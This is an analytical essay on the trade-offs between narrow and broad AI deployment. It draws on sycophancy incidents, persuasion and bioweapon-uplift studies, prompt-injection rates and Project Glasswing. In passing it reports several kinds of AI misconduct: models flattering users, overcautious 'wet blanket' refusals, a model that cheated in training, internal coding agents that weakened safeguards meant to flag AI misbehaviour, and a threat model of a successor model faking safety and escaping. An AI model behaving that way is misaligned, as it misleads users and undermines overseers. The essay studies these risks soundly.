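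OpenAI ran into this problem when it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, not an experiment, so the click-based reward may not be the only cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written a few days earlier, says more simply that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

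Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. This trial was a poor way to find the fault, because user approval was also part of what had gone wrong in training. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

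The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have received bad advice in those few days. OpenAI then added flattery to its pre-release tests and promised that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when user trials looked good.

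The company also admitted that it had not been prepared for one of the main uses of ChatGPT, deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus of its safety work. A company whose agent only draws up rosters is unlikely to be surprised by how people use it.

### Flattery in 2026

Newer models flatter users less, but they still do it where it matters most. Anthropic analysed about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and identified those in which people wanted personal guidance. According to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), an automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships are particularly difficult for a model because it gets only one person's account, and neither subject has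 an agreed set of correct answers.

Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of relationship guidance. It flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and less often on other subjects too. Flattery fell again in Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Such answers can also do harm, because they can put someone off a good idea. Anthropic made these measurements of its own products, and they depend on a classifier's judgment of what a fair answer would have been.

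### Distress and dependence

The most serious allegation against broad assistants is that they have deepened delusions or contributed to deaths. The evidence comes from lawsuits, company figures and controlled studies, and each supports a different claim.

Several families and users have sued AI companies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, cites a 2025 filing in which the Raine family argues that OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-5 shows inadequate testing for behaviour that could lead to tragedies like theirs. According to the audit, the companies say they are working on the problem but tend to dismiss the worst cases as individual tragedies. A filing presents one side's argument, and a court has to decide what caused a particular death. Lawsuits can establish that a kind of harm happens, but not how common it is.

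OpenAI's figures give some idea of scale. According to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), the company's safety teams found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, which would be 1.2 million. These are signs in conversations, not diagnoses. They also don't reveal whether ChatGPT caused anything, because people who already have psychosis use it too. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have become ill without it:

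people harmed = people ill with the assistant − people who would have been ill without it.

Nobody has measured the second number, which could be larger than the first if the assistant persuades more people to get help than it harms. But whatever made them ill, 560,000 people is a large group for a product to respond to badly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of flattery in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. The finding fits the theory that flattery reinforces delusions. But because the study looked at people who had been harmed, it can't establish how often similar conversations end well.

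The controlled evidence concerns much milder effects. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and they measured reliance by whether people wanted to use the model again. Researchers could not ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot. The best causal evidence is therefore limited to small harms in ordinary people, and we can't tell from the existing evidence whether chatbots caused the worst harms or the link is coincidental. This gap shouldn't reassure developers, because severe harms would be hard to prove even if they were fairly common.

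Some users seem to become attached to assistants. ProPakistani reports that after OpenAI made GPT-5 safer, some adults complained that it was colder and that they had "lost a friend". OpenAI then offered a choice of personalities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

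### Persuasion

An assistant that talks to a billion people might also change what they believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive AI can be. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and who had chosen the topics.

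| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Extra points AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary people** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **The best from a tournament of 1,154** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters.

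In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The effects on opinion had mostly faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on new donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

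In these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation with someone who wanted to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the common fear that a company could secretly steer its users. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they told some voters' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified assistant for the next eight weeks, after which some of them had one openly persuasive conversation.

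Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are equivalent to shifts of about one and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. Only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered it after five weeks, and 40% never did, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. People who had more of these conversations weren't more persuaded. The covert group was slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

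This study is the better guide to covert persuasion by a broad assistant, and its results are fairly reassuring. But it tested only one instruction on one issue, and a determined company could train a model to persuade, or could steer it on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues also point out that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

The donation experiment is the more awkward result for the choice between narrow and broad deployment. An AI fundraiser with the narrow task of asking for money persuaded people far better than a general assistant that slipped its opinions into other conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found that general-use models beat standard campaign advertisements when researchers assigned them to persuade. Starting with narrow tasks wouldn't prevent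 this harm if one of those tasks was canvassing.

### Help for people with harmful aims

People who want to cause serious harm can also use a publicly available assistant, and governments and developers worry most about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

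The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks relevant to work with viruses. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

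The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

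The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers, and both newer models and more practised users should have less trouble. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested untrained people working alone, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

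GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that OpenAI calls Critical, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it widely anyway, with stronger protections, and reports that it is much harder to trick than its predecessor. But protections don't improve with every release. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Deploying a broad assistant also requires telling attackers from defenders among strangers, which is harder than choosing a few trusted partners.

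### The defence of breadth

Supporters of starting with broad assistants can reply that an assistant mostly produces text, which a person reads before it has any effect. If ChatGPT drafts a foolish email to a landlord, the tenant can delete it, whereas a rostering agent with permission to publish sends its mistakes straight to the staff.

The reader does provide some protection. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who received flattering feedback on their emails had final emails about as good as everyone else's, and flattery didn't make people change their opinions more often. The biology trial also suggests that turning advice into results takes skill that the text doesn't supply.

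A reader can reject only the mistakes she recognises. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Flattery is even harder to reject because people rate it highly. A reader can therefore check a recipe or a covering letter well, but she is poor at checking advice about a legal question or a quarrel she is part of.

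Scale weakens the protection further. Suppose that people ask an assistant a billion questions a day, that one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and that readers reject 95% of the harmful ones. That still leaves

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 5% = 5,000

people acting on harmful advice every day. The figures are invented, but they show that a check that works well for one person can still fail thousands of times a day.

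Many of the harms are small and reversible. Persuasion fades, most bad advice is about minor matters, and OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within days. But rolling back a model doesn't undo a user's decision to leave a marriage or a job on its advice, and the worst alleged harms are deaths. A developer also has to notice a fault before it can reverse it. The GPT-4o update was so flattering that people soon complained, but milder flattery may last for years because users like it.

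The strongest part of the defence is that a broad assistant can help someone who can't get a doctor's appointment or afford a lawyer, whereas a van-routing agent helps a delivery company and, indirectly, its customers. AI use is uneven, though. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even so, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026, far more than would ever use a company's internal tools. Narrow products for the public, such as a medical assistant, could provide part of this benefit, but someone would have to build one for each need.

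### When the assistant can act

All of these defences assume that the assistant only gives answers, but assistants increasingly take actions too. GPT-6 Astra can do routine office tasks in a user's other software, and in September 2026 OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

A tenant who asks an assistant for advice about a broken boiler can think again before sending her landlord an angry letter. If she tells the assistant to deal with the problem instead, it may send the letter and cancel her rent payment before she can reconsider. Flattery is more dangerous when an assistant can act, because one that takes her side too readily can act on that judgement. A cancelled payment is also harder to reverse than advice she hasn't yet followed.

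A broad assistant with tools can also have the same accidents as a coding agent. It may have access to someone's email, files and bank account, with no engineer to separate the important data from the rest. It is also exposed to prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, about 2,100 of every million attacks would still succeed.

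OpenAI also tested whether Astra would make unauthorised transactions, cause data loss or try to get around controls, and found it significantly less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol. It now monitors all of the model's tool use for customers. But it acknowledges that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere, and that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

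A developer can offer broad conversation without broad permissions by withholding the assistant's ability to spend money, send messages or delete files, or by requiring the user to confirm each of those actions. Confirmation worked very well with ROGUE-AI's simulated user, but a real person who approves 30 calendar changes a day may not read the next request, even if it is for a payment.

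## What each order of release teaches

OpenAI's tests and small user trial did not reveal how much GPT-4o had begun to flatter people, but the public noticed within a weekend. A developer that starts with narrow tasks, such as staff scheduling or refunds, gives up the chance to discover such problems through broad use, at least for a while. A narrow start is worthwhile only if it makes the later broad release safer by enough to outweigh the harm it causes in the meantime.

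### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

The main alternative is *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases a system widely, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and releases a stronger one. Supporters argue that millions of users will run into problems that testers didn't think to look for. They also expect schools, companies and governments to adapt more easily to a series of small improvements than to one big jump.

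OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of releasing a model in stages. The company worried that people would use the language model to mass-produce misleading text, so it spread the release over nine months. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published text samples from all four versions, including the two it was still holding back, so that researchers could train programs to recognise machine-written text.

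At that time, "staged release" meant publishing weaker versions of a model before the strongest one. Most leading American models now stay on their developers' servers, and the term can now mean releasing a weaker model first, starting with a few users, or leaving out features such as web access or fine-tuning. Releasing a weaker model first shows how strangers will behave, but not what a stronger one could do for them. Trusted partners will find faults that appear in ordinary use, but they have no reason to attack the filters. A trial without tools can't show whether the model would delete a database.

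OpenAI still favours wide release. When it announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it wrote that it believes "in broad access", even though it limited the model to a few customers. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode with a member of OpenAI's policy staff, Frazier and Reslan (2026) call iterative deployment "at times, controversial". One objection is that members of the public discover a model's faults by being harmed by them, though most never agreed to be testers.

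### What a good record is worth

Narrow use can produce a clean error rate, because the task has a standard and the developer can count the attempts. How much the rate proves depends on how many attempts there are. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure to establish that failures are rarer than one in 10,000. A refund agent that takes 2,000 actions a day could reach that number in 15 days, if someone checked every action. An agent that draws up one warehouse roster a week would need nearly 600 years. Developers can therefore learn far more from some narrow jobs than from others, and they may learn very little from the safest ones.

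The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, which stops being true when a developer widens a deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI research in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. Both jobs involve software, and the same company's staff assigned them in the same months. A manager who had only seen the agents monitor training runs could not have predicted the 25% success rate.

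A model's good behaviour, like its skill, can be specific to one setting. The Anthropic model that had learned to cheat in training behaved well in chat tests after safety training, but still behaved badly in some tests where it worked as an agent. So a spotless year in one role, such as managing a company's database, would be weak evidence about how a model would behave in another, such as talking to a teenager in distress as a public chatbot.

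Broad use is better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody was measuring. The public's use of ChatGPT made OpenAI realise how many people wanted deeply personal advice from it. But broad use produces poor measurements, because the developer can check few of the answers and hears most about faults that annoy people. An assistant could slightly overstate every user's case in their quarrels without anyone ever noticing, whereas an agent's slightly overgenerous refunds to every customer will appear in the shop's accounts.

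A developer's old record is more useful as evidence if the developer changes one thing at a time. When Google's cooling system went from recommending settings to applying them within tight limits, the buildings, sensors and task stayed much the same, so its earlier recommendations were good evidence of how it would do. If a company moves a rostering agent to purchasing, the agent's rostering record is little evidence of how well it will buy. The company could first have the agent propose purchases while a person still makes them, and compare the two over a few thousand orders. It should include suppliers who try to cheat the agent, and judge the agent on something other than what its training rewarded. If the company later switches to a newer model, it has to repeat much of this work.

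### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2026 two developers each restricted the first outside use of a frontier model because of its hacking skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mythos had already found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

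An update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Narrow work can provide clear success rates like these.

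Anthropic also learned from the project that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. A laboratory test of the model would not have revealed this. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That count is low partly because most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

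Glasswing's partners were vetted organisations with permission to look for flaws, so their work would show what the strong model could do but not whether Anthropic's filters would stop attackers. Anthropic sensibly planned to test new filters first with unvetted users on a weaker Claude Opus model, where a failure would matter less.

Access then changed quickly. The first date below comes from *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay by a member of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

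| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's Mythos-class models |
|---|---|
| **24 February** | Anthropic's own staff |
| **7 April** | About 50 partners, for defensive security work |
| **2 June** | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| **9 June** | The public, through Fable 5; selected partners, through Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards |
| **12 June** | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, after a US government order |
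| **1 July** | Anthropic began restoring access to both |
| **6 October** | Security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access with looser filters |

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had filters strong enough for a public release. Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the whole restricted period lasted less than three months. Anthropic used a cruder safeguard than the precise filters it had hoped for. When a request touches on a dangerous subject, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic set this switch to be cautious and reported that it triggers in under 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless requests.

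The government evidently wasn't satisfied, since three days later it barred foreign nationals, even Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about two weeks later.

The first partners were mostly large technology companies. Anthropic admitted that power, water, healthcare and communications were poorly represented until the June expansion. It also admitted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access eventually. Many of those still waiting for access had software just as vulnerable as the partners' and far fewer engineers to defend it.

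Glasswing is still the best evidence that a narrow start can make a later broad release safer. Some of the benefit came from what Anthropic learned, and some came from the work itself, because users of Fable 5 can't exploit flaws that have been repaired. Most operational tasks, such as planning delivery routes, don't make the world better prepared for a public assistant in this way.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

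OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations had access at first. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested names and officials gave feedback, and that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the general launch.

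This was a limited release of a broad system. The chosen customers could use it for almost any work, so it provides little evidence about starting with narrow tasks. The preview was also short. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and OpenAI described the preview mainly as the best route to that release. Two weeks with 20 approved customers might reveal a serious technical fault, but probably wouldn't show how the model affects people in distress or what a determined criminal could do with it.

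OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. The company has an interest in selling to all of them, but its point about defenders is fair, and Anthropic made it too. By the autumn the ROGUE-AI researchers were running GPT-5.6 in their experiments, and OpenAI planned a restricted period of only days for GPT-6 Astra.

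### The developer's own work as the first use

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for weeks before any partner received it. A frontier model's first real work is usually on its developer's own research and code. In some ways this is an ideal narrow start, because the users are few and expert, can read the agent's records, and sit near the people who can fix it.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

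OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, which could account for some of the rise. Suppose that researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code to run models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The overall rate would be 52%. If experience then led the researchers to make 80% of their requests about monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the model. A developer that relied on the overall rate could easily misjudge whether an agent was ready for wider use.

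Staff are also a poor substitute for the public, and a developer's own code is a risky place for an agent to make mistakes. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report from October, says two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An agent that repairs a shop's website has no opportunity to weaken such safeguards. A fault in training code can also affect the next model and every product built on it.

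Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legally requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for this purpose, as an experiment. The company's wait applies only to research meant to improve AI capabilities, so it can still use the new model for other work in the meantime.

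Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland welcomes the policy but wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more critical. Even on Häggström's optimistic assumption of six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

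Two weeks is enough time to run prepared tests, but it may be too short to discover unexpected problems, given that Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip.

### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that it can be dangerous to keep a model from the public while its developer goes on using it. The essay is mostly concerned with AI that seizes power, either for its own ends or for a small group of people. It describes a cycle with two steps:

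1. A developer's staff use a new model for AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The developer releases the successor. If it is able to take over and inclined to, it does. Otherwise it goes to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

Safety checks at the second step, where the catastrophe happens, would probably come too late. According to the essay, the model that did the research determines the successor's goals. A successor capable of taking over might also be able to pass the checks by pretending to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company's computers. The decisive moment would have been when the developer first let the earlier model do research.

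Delaying public release also widens the gap between the models a developer uses and those everyone else can examine. Outside researchers have weaker systems to study, governments have less warning, and the company gains power over its customers and competitors. The essay therefore recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It also recommends that, once models can do nearly all of AI research, companies release each model publicly before using it for that research.

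It also says that models should start in lower-stakes settings than AI research, which partly supports starting with operational tasks. A developer could give a new model to support desks and delivery companies before letting it work on its own training code. But the essay wouldn't support limiting the release to a few selected partners, because it argues that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one.

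The argument depends on AI doing most of the research, which it did not do in 2026. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is changing fast. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The argument was mostly theoretical at the start of the year, but it could soon apply to real decisions.

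Misuse is the most immediate objection to a broad release. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have searched for the same flaws as Glasswing's partners. In late May, maintainers still hadn't patched 455 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Having more people look for flaws would not have helped volunteers who already had more reports than they could handle. A wider release might have helped companies that repair their own code, which used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

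The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term once a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but its author didn't think Mythos had reached that level and would have released it soon after training. That may be right about global catastrophe, but a wave of attacks on hospitals, though far less severe, would still justify a few months' wait. Preventing misuse is a much weaker reason for long delays, because rivals will eventually have similar models anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have them within six to twelve months.

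Another reply also concerns rivals. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Both would speed up the field and shrink the leading developer's advantage, leaving that developer less time to be careful. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback but doesn't estimate either. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. If those blocks work, a developer could release a model for nearly everything else without giving its competitors a new tool for AI research.

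## Commercial and legal incentives

A developer that blocks its public model from frontier AI research gives up sales to protect its lead. Starting with narrow tasks means giving up far more sales, for long enough to learn something useful. The argument for a narrow start assumes that commercial and legal incentives won't lead the developer or its customers to lift the limits too soon.

### One expensive model, many cheap uses

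Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gave the first detailed look at its finances. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

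Developing a model costs the same whether it ends up with one use or thousands. If *F* is the cost of development, *n* the number of products that run on the model, and *a* the cost of adapting and running it for each one, then

cost per product = F/n + a.

Suppose that *F* is $1 billion and *a* is $1 million. A rostering agent that was the model's only product would have to bring in more than $1 billion to break even. If the model supported 1,000 products, each would have to bring in $2 million. A developer that confines its newest model to a few operational tasks keeps *n* small after spending *F*.

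Starting with narrow tasks also delays revenue. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. A developer that kept every new model on narrow work for six months would miss the period in which a model normally earns most of its money. Some customers would use the developer's older models in the meantime, so the size of the loss depends on whether rivals wait too.

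Anthropic can't easily afford to lose customers to a rival. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power and equipment, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. That is $441 billion, or more than six years of sales at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, a figure that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes from Bloomberg. Anthropic doesn't owe it all at once, but *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave whenever they like.

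Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. Anthropic's record so far is mixed. It held Mythos back from the public, but for less than three months.

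### From suggestions to actions

Customers have their own reasons to widen an agent's permissions. Suppose a warehouse manager spends three hours a week on the roster. An agent that drafts it might cut this to one hour, which she spends checking the draft and entering it into the rostering program. Nearly all the time she could still save is spent checking. As the agent's drafts improve, that hour looks more wasteful, and the obvious next step is to let the agent publish the roster itself.

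Google's cooling system also went from recommending settings to applying them. Google replaced the human step with software limits, so in that case giving the system more permission didn't mean checking it less.

The same change can happen without any decision by the developer, as with Claude Code. Nolan describes settings that let users decide when the agent must ask before acting. Some programmers let it do more on its own, partly to save time. Alexey Grigorev wrote that by doing so he had removed the checks that should have protected his course data. Anthropic can set cautious defaults, but it can't keep the product narrow unless it stops customers from changing them, and it has little commercial reason to do that. The investment firm InterCapital reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue (its current sales projected over a year) rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion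 in February 2026.

### What customers pay for

By late 2026 Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A business that pays for bug fixes or rosters can usually tell when they are bad, and it can switch providers, so developers have a strong reason to make agents reliable. But the business is also paying to reduce its costs, and much of the saving comes from employing fewer people, including those who would have checked the work.

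OpenAI earns money from advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and fees for use of its models through the API. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is at most about a dollar per user per year. A business customer that pays $100,000 a year brings in as much as advertising to about 100,000 users. To earn more from advertising, OpenAI needs more users, more frequent visits or more valuable ads.

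OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT when they are choosing software, planning a renovation or looking for a job. A boiler company that advertises there wants users to buy its boiler even when another would be better for them. Even if the ads never affect the answers, OpenAI earns more when users return more often, and in experiments people were more willing to return to an assistant that flattered them.

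The different ways of charging therefore reward different things:

| Source of revenue | The developer earns more when | Useful effect | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business contracts** | Customers renew | Reliable work | Fewer checks and fewer staff |
| **Fees for use** | Customers run the model more | Models that people find useful | Long or needless runs |
| **Subscriptions** | Users keep paying | An assistant that people value | Flattery and attachment |
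| **Advertising** | Users visit often | Free access | Pressure to hold attention |

Subscriptions give a company less incentive than advertising does to increase the time users spend, because a heavy user pays the same fee as a light one but costs more to serve. Companies can resist these incentives. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days even though early users had liked it.

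### Pressure on staff to use AI

People who use agents at work often have targets of their own. Amazon kept an internal leaderboard of its staff's AI use. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company closed the leaderboard because of "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI use to look productive. Developers measure and charge for AI use in tokens, which are small units of text. Amazon's engineers had gamed their score in the same way that the dispatch agent could game its on-time rate.

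In October 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. It now asks them to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, and warns that heavy use can add cost and complexity without improving results, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that Amazon still expects AI to be central to software development.

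Nolan describes similar pressure across the industry. Executives have heard about enormous gains at AI companies and push their engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. One engineer in London said their company had cheaper staff write code with AI, then lost the savings when it had to pay senior engineers to fix it. In a 2025 survey by Fastly, an internet services company, nearly 30% of senior engineers said correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. David Loker of CodeRabbit suggests that managers may not notice because they can easily measure how much code a team produces, but not the problems it causes later.

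Amazon disputes part of this account. In March 2026 it held a meeting about a series of outages. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly one and that only one of the incidents involved AI. It blamed that incident on a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

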